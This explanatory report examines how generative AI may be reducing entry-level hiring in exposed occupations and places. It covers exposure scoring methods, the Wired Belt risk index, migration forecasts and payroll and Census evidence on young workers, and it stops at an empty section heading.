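# Where generative AI is cutting entry-level jobs: the evidence on places, young workers and migration

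## Background: local labor markets, entry-level jobs and exposure to AI

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, computer code and images on request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. By May 2026, 45% of American workers were using such tools in their jobs, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Over the same years, US employers hired fewer early-career workers (those aged about 22 to 25) in the occupations where the tools can do the most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that by June 2026 these occupations employed 19% fewer people of that age than they would have if employment in that age group had grown as fast as it did in less affected jobs. Economists disagree about how much of that gap AI has caused. They also disagree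 about what it means for places, because software, finance and office jobs cluster in particular cities, and a city that stops offering first jobs may lose the young people who would have come for them.

### Local labor markets and how they adjust

A local labor market is the area within which people can change jobs without moving house. Many people commute across county lines, so American researchers often use commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people live and work. The US Department of Agriculture devised them in the 1980s, and the USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* sets out the current method. For each pair of counties, statisticians add the commuters going in both directions and divide by the smaller county's workforce. If 2,000 people commute from a county with 10,000 workers to a larger neighbor and 500 commute the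 other way, the link is 2,500 / 10,000, or 0.25. Statisticians merge the most closely linked counties first and stop when the average link drops to about 0.023. For 2020, this method grouped 3,222 counties into 592 preliminary zones.

Metropolitan areas are more familiar than commuting zones, but commuting zones cover the whole country, while the official list of metropolitan and smaller "micropolitan" areas leaves out 61% of counties, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. However, the preliminary 2020 commuting zones group San Diego with three counties near Lake Tahoe, about nine hours' drive away.

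When demand for workers falls in one of these areas, the local labor market can adjust in four ways. Pay can drop until employers find it worth keeping their workers. If pay does not drop, employment does, and economists measure this with the employment rate, the share of the working-age population that has a job. Workers can also switch to another occupation or industry nearby, which protects the employment rate but often lowers their earnings, since some of their skills are of no use in the new job. Finally, net migration, the number of people moving in minus the number moving out, can fall because residents leave or newcomers stop arriving.

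Migration makes the employment rate hard to interpret. Suppose a town has 100 working-age adults, 70 of them in work, and permanently loses five jobs. Its employment rate falls from 70% to 65%. If seven adults then leave and the number of jobs stays at 65, the rate returns to about 70% (65 out of 93) although no employer has added a job. A quick recovery in the rate can therefore mean either that employment has grown or that people have left.

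### Laying people off and not hiring them

Employers can cut staff by raising separations (workers leaving, by layoff or by choice) or by hiring fewer people. These methods affect age groups differently. A firm might, for example, have 400 staff in one occupation, with 40 aged 22 to 25 (ten at each age) and 360 older. Each year it hires ten 22-year-olds, ten 25-year-olds turn 26, and ten older staff retire or quit, so headcount stays at 400.

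Suppose the firm now halves its intake to five a year and lays nobody off. After one year it has 35 young workers, and after four years it has 20. The older group still numbers 360, because the full-sized intakes of earlier years keep ageing into it. Total staff has fallen by 5% and young staff by 50%. If the firm had instead laid off 20 people in proportion to the size of each age group, it would have lost two young workers and 18 older ones, or 5% of each group. The hiring cut doesn't begin to shrink the older group until the fifth year, when the first small intake turns 26.

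Real firms also recruit older people, so the contrast is smaller in practice, but the pattern matches what employers report. For *Working with AI* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, interviewed people at 58 firms that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, though these firms are Anthropic's customers and do not represent all employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using records from the payroll company ADP, also attribute the gap among young workers mainly to reduced hiring, and find that employers have adjusted headcount rather than base pay.

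Hiring cuts are also harder to see than layoffs. The government's household survey records a laid-off analyst as an unemployed analyst. A graduate who was never hired as an analyst often has no previous occupation to report and, as Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory point out, may have stayed in an existing job, taken a different one or gone back to school. The graduate may also live in another city, so a local hiring slump can reduce the number of people moving in while barely raising local unemployment.

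### How researchers score exposure

An occupation's AI exposure score measures how much of its work generative AI could do, or how much of it people already do with AI. A high score does not show whether the occupation will lose or gain jobs. If AI lets a web designer work twice as fast, a client may need half as many designers, or websites may become so cheap that clients order three times as many.

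Most studies start from ratings of what AI models could do, especially those in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, took the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database, which lists some 19,000 tasks by occupation, and asked human raters and GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two score 1, five score 0.5 and three score 0, would score 0.45.

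By the human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 if only unaided models count, 0.30 with the usual half credit for tasks that need extra software, and 0.46 with full credit. More than half of the usual score therefore comes from tasks that need software that may not have existed. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, re-rated the tasks with seven newer models and varied the credit. Their preferred index, which they tuned to data on actual use, classed fewer workers as exposed than the 2023 ratings do at half credit, but more at no credit. They regard the amount of credit as a choice that no data can settle.

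Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. Their raters knew language models well but were unfamiliar with most occupations, and a list of tasks may leave out the unwritten knowledge a job depends on. They also did not try to separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy analysts still use these ratings, although they describe the models of early 2023. Updating the ratings is difficult because newer models disagree. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models and got average exposures that differed 3.6-fold. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Northwestern University's plain-language account of the work, gives the range as 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. The models also ranked occupations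 differently, which matters more because most studies compare more-exposed with less-exposed groups. For example, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 placed them much lower.

The rubric may be part of the problem. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses a different one, based on how readily AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback). With that rubric, the task scores of different rating models correlate at 0.87 to 0.90.

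A second group of measures is based on how people use AI. For its Economic Index, Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks and classifies them as automation, where the user delegates the work to Claude, or augmentation, where the two collaborate. Massenkoff and McCrory used these data to build a score called observed exposure. A task counts if it appears often enough in work-related traffic and was rated feasible in Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings classed 94% of tasks as feasible for a language model, while Claude's observed coverage was 33%.

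Usage data record what people do with AI, but only on one company's product. About 30% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 user survey worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for a similar share of Claude use but only 4% of American jobs. The split between automating and assisting uses also depends on how people reach Claude. Anthropic classed 77% of uses as automation among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, compared with about 50% on its chat website. A task may score low because AI cannot do it or because people use a rival product for it. Massenkoff and McCrory had never observed Claude authorizing drug refills, for example, though the 2023 raters had reasonably marked that task as fully exposed.

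Observed exposure is also not an independent check on the ratings. It counts only tasks that the 2023 raters marked as feasible, so a task they scored at zero stays at zero however often people use Claude for it, as Mouchel and colleagues point out. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) raises the same objection to treating such hybrid scores as evidence of adoption.

Assigning a conversation to an occupation is also difficult, because the software has only the text and not the person's job. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. People in other occupations edit too, so a lawyer polishing a brief ends up in the same category as a copy editor.

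Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 adults in each of four waves from August 2025 to May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they regularly did with AI. Adoption ranged from 87% among computer and information research scientists to 5% among animal caretakers. Exposure ratings accounted for between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the rating used. Clerical workers in particular used AI less than their high ratings would predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills.

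Surveys miss AI that runs unnoticed inside other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. A larger gap for studying job loss is that only people with jobs are asked about using AI at work, so the surveys miss cases where a company's automated system answers calls that a new hire would once have taken.

### From occupations to places

To score a place, researchers average the national occupation scores over the local mix of jobs:

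Local exposure = Σ (share of local jobs in an occupation × national exposure score of that occupation), summed over all occupations.

Economists call this a shift-share measure because it combines local shares with a national number. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, calculates it for Abilene, Texas. The city has 50 chief executives, which multiplied by their score of 0.63 adds 31.5 to the total. The total for all occupations is 31,890.5, and dividing it by the 63,940 workers covered gives a local exposure of 0.50.

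Two invented cities illustrate what causes the result. Northport has a large share of graduates and of software, finance and research jobs. Millbrook has factories, warehouses and a few call centers.

| Occupation group | National score | Northport's job share | Millbrook's job share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, finance, research | 0.6 | 30% | 5% |
| Office support, customer service | 0.5 | 20% | 25% |
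| Health care, teaching | 0.2 | 20% | 25% |
| Production, transport, building, food | 0.1 | 30% | 45% |

For Northport the sum is 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.35. For Millbrook it is 0.03 + 0.125 + 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.25. The job mix is the only local fact in either sum. A software developer has the same exposure score in both cities, and the formula doesn't include how many of each city's workers are young or whether its employers have bought any AI.

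The choice of national score also changes the local exposure estimates. Suppose a researcher replaces capability ratings with survey data and the score for office support drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Northport's exposure falls by 17%, to 0.29, and Millbrook's by 30%, to 0.175, so the call-center town now looks much safer. The choice matters in practice too. Yin and colleagues' estimate of the effect on county-level employment changed from a statistically significant fall to an insignificant rise depending on which AI model had rated the occupations.

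### What comparing places can and cannot reveal

Once places are scored for exposure, the usual next step is a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in the less exposed place after some event, here the release of ChatGPT, from the change in the more exposed one. Suppose both cities started with an employment rate of 74%, and the rate has since fallen to 72% in Northport, the more exposed city, and to 73% in Millbrook. The difference in differences is −2 − (−1) = −1 percentage point. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both cities equally, such as a rise in interest rates that slowed hiring everywhere.

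The comparison also removes any effect of AI common to both cities. It measures only a relative effect, the gap between more-exposed and less-exposed places, which is consistent with very different national outcomes. If Northport had stayed at 74% while Millbrook rose to 75%, the comparison would still give −1. With cities of equal size, the national employment rate would have risen by 0.5 points in this case, but fallen by 1.5 in the original example. AI could plausibly push Millbrook's employment either way. Its factories might sell less to Northport's out-of-work graduates, or its firms might grow because software and legal advice have become cheaper. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge the same limitation in their comparison of occupations, since they would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if it happened in parallel for all workers.

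To get a national total, a researcher has to add an assumption, such as that AI has no effect in a place with zero exposure. The two cities differ by 0.10 in exposure and by one point in employment, so each 0.10 of exposure goes with a loss of one point. Under that assumption, average exposure of 0.30 implies a national loss of three points. This is twice the loss in the first case, while in the second case national employment rose.

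Economic Policy's *AI adoption and jobs* summarizes a published estimate of this kind by Alessandra Bonfiglioli and colleagues, who compared commuting zones from 2000 to 2020, mostly before generative AI. They measured each zone's exposure from its initial industry mix and the national growth of AI-related jobs in those industries. They estimated that AI adoption lowered the average zone's employment rate by 0.6 percentage points relative to a hypothetical place with no AI adoption. That baseline was not observed in the data, unlike the differences between zones.

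Even the relative effect is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the event. The standard check is to look for a pre-trend, a gap that was already opening beforehand. If Northport had fallen behind Millbrook by half a point over an equally long period before November 2022, half of the one-point gap may be a continuation of that decline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports a pre-trend in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report some divergence between more- and less-exposed occupations before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. They add that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, and they present the gap that has opened since as a description of the labor market, not an estimate of what AI caused.

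## Three views of where the losses will fall and how long they will last

Most people who have written about AI and local job losses hold one of three views. Some expect knowledge-heavy cities (metropolitan areas with many graduates and many office, software, finance or research jobs) to go through a lasting slump like the one in factory towns. Bhaskar Chakravorti, who leads the Digital Planet group at Tufts University, calls these cities the Wired Belt. Others expect the same cities to be hit but think workers and cities will adjust. A third group thinks hiring has slowed across the country, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and that AI is not causing a regional slump.

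### The Wired Belt: knowledge cities as the next factory towns

Chakravorti argues that generative AI can write, code and analyze, which is what well-paid graduates do, whereas earlier machines mostly replaced routine and physical work. An employer whose analysts work faster can get the same output from fewer of them, and often starts by hiring fewer juniors. Those analysts live in a few metropolitan areas because employers went there for the talent and the wealthy customers. When analysts lose their pay, local businesses lose sales, so the damage spreads to people whose work AI cannot do. The new industries that AI creates also grow somewhere else. Chakravorti (2026), in *The prophet of the ‘Wired Belt’ says capitalism is finally eating itself*, compares this to the car, which brought jobs to Detroit but destroyed the horse-drawn buggy industry in Cincinnati and in Amesbury, Massachusetts.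 A city that lost its jobs, its customers and the replacement industries together would have little to recover with.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) draws the same comparison in *The 1970s gave us industrial decline. A.I. could bring something worse*. He thinks today's cities may be overlooking the threat from AI, as manufacturing towns overlooked the threat from new technology.

In March 2026 Chakravorti's group published the American AI Jobs Risk Index, which estimates how many jobs each occupation and place could lose. The index includes exposure scores, but the researchers calculate job losses separately, from records of what people do with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot. Digital Planet sets out the method:

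1. For each type of work activity, the researchers divide its share of AI use by its share of all the work Americans do. An activity that makes up 2% of AI use and 1% of work scores 2.
2. These scores have no natural unit, so the researchers assume that the most heavily automated tasks are already 25% automated and scale all the others to match.
3. They move every task the same distance along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which automation starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The distance they chose takes a task from 1% automated to 60%, from 10% to 94%, and from 25% to 98%.
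4. They shrink each occupation's workload accordingly and convert the change into jobs with a formula that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson fitted to employment changes in recent decades. The formula also takes account of expertise. If AI removes an occupation's easier tasks, fewer people qualify for what is left and predicted employment falls further. If it removes the harder tasks, more people qualify and the loss is smaller.
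5. They reduce the predicted loss for physical jobs, in some cases to zero, and then multiply it by the number of people in the occupation in each area and by their median pay.

By this calculation, computer programmers lose 55% of their jobs, management analysts 31% and financial analysts 25%, while roofers and dishwashers lose less than 1%. San Jose has the highest share of jobs at risk of any metropolitan area, at 9.9%. University towns such as Durham, Boulder and Ann Arbor are also near the top. Nationally, 9.3 million of the 151 million jobs analyzed are at risk, or about 6%.

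The two income figures cited from the index, $757 billion and $1.5 trillion a year, come from different scenarios for how fast employers adopt AI, and each goes with its own number of jobs, as Chakravorti explains in the Financial Times' *America’s coming revolt is in the ‘wired belt’*.

| Adoption | Jobs at risk | Annual income at risk | Share of US wages and salaries | Income per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
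| Slow | 2.7 million | $200 billion | 2% | about $74,000 |
| Median | 9.3 million | $757 billion | 7.5% | about $81,000 |
| Fast | 19.5 million | $1.5 trillion | 15% | about $77,000 |

Press coverage has sometimes mixed figures from different rows. Angelo (2026), in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, pairs 9.3 million jobs with $200 billion, which would mean that the average lost job paid about $21,500, far too little for a group that includes so many programmers and analysts. The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* calls $757 billion the "midpoint" of the range, but that figure is the result for the median adoption path. The midpoint between $200 billion and $1.5 trillion is $850 billion.

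The income figure also includes the full pay of every lost job, without subtracting what workers earn if they find another. It is based on median pay, although Digital Planet notes that AI usually affects entry-level workers most. If juniors bear most of the losses, the true income loss per job is smaller than the figure implies.

The most important choice in the forecast is how far to move tasks along the curve. Digital Planet's summary gives a horizon of two to five years, but its methodology says the distance has no set conversion into years. A shorter distance hardly changes the forecast for tasks that people already hand to AI, but greatly lowers it for other tasks. If the researchers had moved tasks three units instead of five, a task now 25% automated would still reach 87%, but a task now 1% automated would reach only 17% instead of 60%. Digital Planet's own results are similarly sensitive,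 with 33 occupations that employ 4.9 million workers losing less than 10% of their jobs in some scenarios and more than 40% in others.

The step from tasks to jobs is uncertain too. Autor and Thompson's formula describes decades in which occupations both gained and lost tasks, whereas Digital Planet's projection only removes tasks. The index also leaves out new jobs, because the researchers consider the evidence on job creation too thin. One of its headline results, that each extra percentage point of automation eliminates 0.75% of jobs, comes from this model and has not been observed in firms that use AI. Digital Planet describes the results as scenarios rather than a forecast.

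Chakravorti most often quotes the comparison that Wired Belt metros face 3.6 times the job loss and 5.2 times the income loss of Rust Belt cities. These are probably ratios of total losses, not of rates. Since no metro has more than 9.9% of its jobs at risk, a 3.6-fold gap in rates would put the Rust Belt below 2.8%, less than half the national average. New York has more than 600,000 of the jobs at risk, mainly because it is so large. The share of jobs at risk is a better guide to how hard a city would be hit, and San Jose's share is about one and a half times the national average.

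The index covers only the initial loss, not whether laid-off analysts find other work, move away or spend less at local shops. The claim that the slump would last therefore depends on the comparison with factory towns and on the premise that new industries will grow elsewhere. Angelo reports a more optimistic reading of that comparison from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Slok argues that cheap Chinese inputs made American manufacturers more productive and helped raise real manufacturing value by 50% between 2001 and 2024, and he expects AI to have a similar effect. But his figure is national, and output can grow across a country while particular towns lose their factories.

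Chakravorti also advises companies to hedge by building up staff in cheaper and less exposed cities, including Columbus, Nashville, Kansas City and Pittsburgh. If many companies did so, the jobs would move rather than disappear, and how workers fared would depend on whether they could move too.

### Adjustment: the losses cluster, but people move

In *Could Savannah be the Next San Jose?*, Scott Abrahams of Louisiana State University and Frank Levy, an emeritus professor at MIT, combine existing exposure ratings with data on places. They find much the same geographic pattern, with highly educated coastal cities the most affected. Their abstract, which Jayakumar reproduces in *How A.I. Could Reshape the Economic Geography of America*, sets out what they expect to follow. They identify three ways people and places adjusted to the decline of manufacturing employment after 1980 and apply them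 to AI.

After 1980, some factory workers went to college to qualify for knowledge jobs, and many left hard-hit cities in the Northeast and Midwest for the coasts, as Morris explains in *Rochester and the looming disruption of artificial intelligence*. Abrahams and Levy predict that graduates displaced by AI will move to smaller, less exposed cities, and that demand for four-year degrees, which had been a way out of the factory slump, will fall. They also expect political polarization to ease as the affected people move, provided the government can keep the pace of change moderate.

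Abrahams and Levy expect people to move because a city cannot change its mix of industries quickly. In Business Report's *Will AI take jobs away from Baton Rouge professionals?*, Abrahams says that people adjust faster than places do, "which is why we're predicting they might relocate." To predict where, the two looked for larger metros with low exposure, many graduates and fairly affordable housing, because graduates tend to prefer living among other graduates and expensive housing would keep newcomers out. They found 23, including Savannah, Rochester, Chattanooga and Houston. Several, such as Akron, Buffalo, Dayton and Toledo, are old industrial cities that lost people in the last wave of job losses.

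The cities that graduates leave need not collapse. The Star's *How AI could reshape the economic geography of America* (2024) reports two economists' point that San Francisco, New York, Boston and similar cities have been among the most resilient in the country. Advisor Perspectives' *The Next Great Job Churn Is Already Starting* (2025) adds that much of the AI industry is in San Francisco, so jobs in other kinds of AI-assisted knowledge work could replace some of the software jobs the city loses.

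One of the forecast's two weak points is its precedent. Factory workers who moved to the coasts after 1980 may have found better jobs, but their moves did not save the places they left. Rochester's working population shrank because its workers adjusted by leaving. The history of manufacturing therefore supports Abrahams and Levy's optimism about people more than optimism about San Francisco, which has to rest on that city's record of recovery.

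It is also unclear what work the new arrivals would do. A metro scores low on exposure because relatively few of its people write, code or analyze for a living. Savannah is safer than San Jose partly because it has fewer of the jobs that a displaced analyst is trained for, so it would have to create more of them. *The Star* describes two start-ups that moved to Chattanooga, one from Miami and one from San Diego. The founder of the San Diego firm, which has 26 employees, found it easier to recruit there because of the affordable housing and good supply of educated workers. Those advantages fit Abrahams and Levy's criteria, but both firms moved for ordinary business reasons, and two small companies could not employ thousands of graduates.

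Workers do not all have to move in order to adjust. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, asked how easily people in exposed occupations could change jobs if they had to. They scored 356 occupations on four things that affect how people fare after a layoff:

- savings, because people with money in the bank can hold out for a suitable job;
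- age, because older workers find new jobs less often;
- how densely populated the places are where the occupation's workers live, because workers in dense areas change jobs at lower cost;
- how far their skills transfer to other occupations, with more weight on occupations that the government expects to grow.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million, or about 70%, are in jobs with above-median capacity to adapt. These include software developers, lawyers and financial managers, the same kind of workers that the Tufts index ranks as most at risk. Another 6.1 million work in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptability, and about 86% of them are women. The 6.1 million include about 2.5 million office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, 965,000 receptionists and other front-desk staff, and 831,000 medical secretaries.

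This group lives in different places from the software developers. Highly exposed workers with a strong capacity to adapt are concentrated in San Jose, Seattle and other technology hubs. The more vulnerable workers make up between 2.4% and 6.9% of employment in each metro, with the highest shares in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, and Springfield, Illinois. So the places with the most exposed jobs may not be where losing one does the most harm.

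The 70% figure is based on occupational averages, so a 23-year-old software developer gets the score of the average developer, including savings that few people of that age have. The index also covers only people who hold a job, so it leaves out graduates who never found a first one. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from localized layoffs, after which related occupations were still hiring. If AI reduced demand for many related occupations at once, which is the situation Chakravorti has in mind, the number of available jobs could matter more than a worker's savings or skills. A programmer's transferable skills help less if the neighboring occupations are also cutting staff, and living in a dense city helps less if the city's main industries are all shrinking. The finding is therefore reassuring about moderate losses but much less informative about a collapse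 in demand for office work.

### A national slump with other causes

People who hold the third view do not accept that AI has caused a shock to the job market. They argue that hiring of young workers has slowed across the country and that jobs exposed to AI were already weakening before ChatGPT arrived, which points to causes such as higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. AI can take over some of a job's tasks without replacing the worker, who can spend more time on the others. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* offers this as a reason why AI might automate many tasks but relatively few jobs. On this view, a weak market for graduates in San Francisco is mostly a national slump in a city with many software firms, and it should ease when hiring picks up.

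*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, also sees no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. In May 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Both can be right, since McCrory describes the present and Amodei was describing the next few years. But national figures show no sign yet of a rise in unemployment on that scale.

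Pay does not fit the pattern of mass replacement either, since replacing workers in large numbers would be expected to put pressure on their pay. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. They used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the less exposed occupations so that their combined path matches that of the exposed ones before the release.

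But average earnings can also rise because employers stop hiring juniors. Suppose an occupation has eight experienced workers on $100,000 and two juniors on $60,000, for an average of $92,000. If the juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises about 9% to $100,000, although no one has had a raise. Higher average earnings in exposed occupations are therefore good evidence that demand for these workers has not collapsed overall, but they don't show whether young people can still get in with much certainty.

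Layoff announcements are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accused some firms of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Chakravorti points to Meta, which cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026 while moving money into AI. Angelo notes that Meta and Microsoft cut staff partly to pay for AI infrastructure, which is different from AI doing their work. In April 2026 unemployment in the technology sector was 3.8%, up slightly but still below the overall rate of 4.3%.

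### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others.

The first is how much of the fall in young hiring would have happened without AI. If interest rates and the aftermath of the pandemic explain most of the fall, hiring in exposed and less exposed occupations should recover roughly together. If AI explains it, exposed occupations should lag behind even when employers are hiring again. The answer also depends on what counts as a job lost to AI. When a company cuts staff to pay for data centers, those people lose their jobs because of AI spending, even if no AI system does their work. The loss to the city is the same either way.

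Chakravorti assumes, as do Abrahams and Levy, that places more exposed to AI will lose more jobs, so that San Jose suffers more than Savannah. But employers in an exposed city may be hiring people to build AI products, and clerical workers in state capitals may have a harder time than programmers on the coast. Even a wider gap between cities would not show that AI was the cause, because a software slump unrelated to AI would also hit San Jose harder.

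People who hold the third view expect local weakness to pass with the national slump, while Chakravorti's comparison with factory towns implies it will last for decades. Abrahams and Levy fall in between, expecting individual workers to recover sooner than the industries around them. Four years after ChatGPT's release, it is not yet possible to tell from the data whether recovery is slow or the losses are permanent, and much of the argument therefore relies on how earlier shocks turned out.

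Abrahams and Levy's forecast depends on graduates moving in large numbers, but Advisor Perspectives warns that a dysfunctional housing market is holding back moves between states. Even if graduates do move, this can help them while hurting businesses in the places they leave. If an analyst leaves San Jose and finds work in Rochester, for example, the analyst has adjusted successfully but a café in San Jose has lost a customer.

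## What has happened to hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its records to study firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers under 70. Using the same firms throughout ensures that changes in employment do not come from companies joining or leaving ADP. But the sample leaves out firms that closed during the period, and it overrepresents large firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and workers in exposed occupations.

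The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* and counting tasks that need extra software at half weight. About 30% of the sample had no recorded job title, so where possible they used the same worker's title from another month. They compared the two most exposed groups, which include software development and customer service, with the other three.

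Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown like the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 workers at the start). Nearly half of this shortfall comes from growth in less exposed jobs. If employment in those jobs had not changed, the shortfall would have been only 11%. By the same calculation, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

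Older workers saw no similar decline. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew about 10%, much like employment in less exposed jobs. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. The gap was about 5 points for workers aged 26 to 30, and about 3 points or less in either direction for every group over 30. A collapse in overall demand for the work of software firms or call centers would have hurt their older staff too. But the age pattern does not rule out a general hiring freeze, because young people depend more on new openings than people who already have jobs.

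Employers have not cut pay in the same way. Because losing junior staff changes average pay, the researchers also looked separately at workers who stayed with one firm and at new hires. Real base pay for those who stayed grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young hires had no obvious link to exposure. These figures exclude bonuses and shares, which make up more of the pay in exposed, high-income jobs.

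### Why the headline number changed

In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 13% relative decline, and 16% in a later version of the study. The 19% figure was calculated differently, so treating the three as one series would exaggerate how fast the gap has grown.

The earlier figures came from a regression that compares more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. If a firm cuts all its hiring because its loans have become expensive, the regression removes that cut and keeps only the difference between, say, the firm's analysts and drivers. For the 2026 revision, the researchers improved how they match ADP's job codes to exposure ratings and began filling in missing codes. The raw pattern stayed much the same, but the within-firm estimates changed. Under the original rules about which firms to include, the estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations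 is now about 5%, which is less than half the August 2025 figure and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth held up, at about 12%.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, concede that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI has caused. They now lead with the plain comparison because it needs no modeling choices. This makes the 19% easier to check, but it includes any effect of firm-level shocks, which the older figures were designed to remove.

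### Fewer hires, and fewer departures too

In the payroll study, a hire is someone who is on a firm's books this month but was not last month, and a separation is the reverse. The annual rate for each is the year's total divided by headcount at the start of the year. Since 2022 both rates have fallen for all ages and at all levels of exposure. Among young workers, departures from the most exposed occupations fell at least as steeply as departures from the least exposed, the opposite of what a wave of layoffs would produce. Hiring rates, however, diverged between these occupations after 2022. Some of the drop in hiring may only reflect fewer people quitting, which leaves firms with fewer places to fill.

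Government records show a similar pattern. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, counts hires of 22-to-24-year-olds by industry and state. The records do not identify occupations, so the count for software publishing in Colorado, for example, includes the firms' receptionists and cleaners. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, hires dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. Over the next ten quarters, employment of this age group fell 12% there, after statistical adjustment, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker attributes the fall in employment mainly to the drop in hires, and finds that in most sectors of the economy, greater exposure was associated with weaker hiring. The abrupt timing is consistent with AI being the cause, although Tucker also finds some shifts in trend beginning around the start of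 the pandemic.

By early 2025 the hiring rate in the exposed cells had largely recovered. The rate is hires divided by employment, and it rose because employment had shrunk, not because employers had gone back to hiring as many people. Suppose some firms have 1,000 young workers. Each quarter a fifth of them leave or grow too old for the group, and the firms hire 200 replacements, so the hiring rate is 20%. The firms then cut hiring to 176 a quarter, and the rate falls to 17.6%. Ten quarters later they have only about 893 young workers, so the rate is back up to 19.7%, even though they are still hiring 24 fewer young people each quarter than before the cut.

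Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used more recent figures from the same Census records, covering 21 states to the end of 2025. Since the year before ChatGPT's release, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds had fallen about 13% in the most exposed fifth of industries and risen about 9% in the others. Employment in the exposed industries was therefore 20% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. This is close to the payroll study's 19%, even though that study sorts people by occupation rather than industry.

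Meng and Chen's results from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, are much weaker. In that survey, the number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed. It still fell by about 12% relative to older workers, but this gap shrinks to 2%, too small to distinguish from zero, when Meng and Chen give every occupation in every state equal weight. They also found age gaps of similar size in the Census records after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed, though in those periods employment of older workers in exposed industries fell as well.

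Meng and Chen also explain how researchers using the same records can disagree about hiring and separations. Suppose a firm hires 100 young people in a quarter, 30 of them leave before the quarter ends, and 80 existing staff leave too. Counting everyone gives 100 hires and 110 separations. Counting only people present at the start or end of the quarter gives 70 hires and 80 separations. Headcount falls by ten either way. If the 30 short jobs then disappear and nothing else changes, hiring falls 30% by the first method and doesn't change by the second. A reported collapse in hiring may therefore partly reflect the loss of very short jobs, which would matter less to a graduate looking for a career.

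Employers in France, where permanent contracts give staff more protection, seem to have adjusted in a similar way. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, and that contract terminations also fell. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

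### Firms that adopted AI

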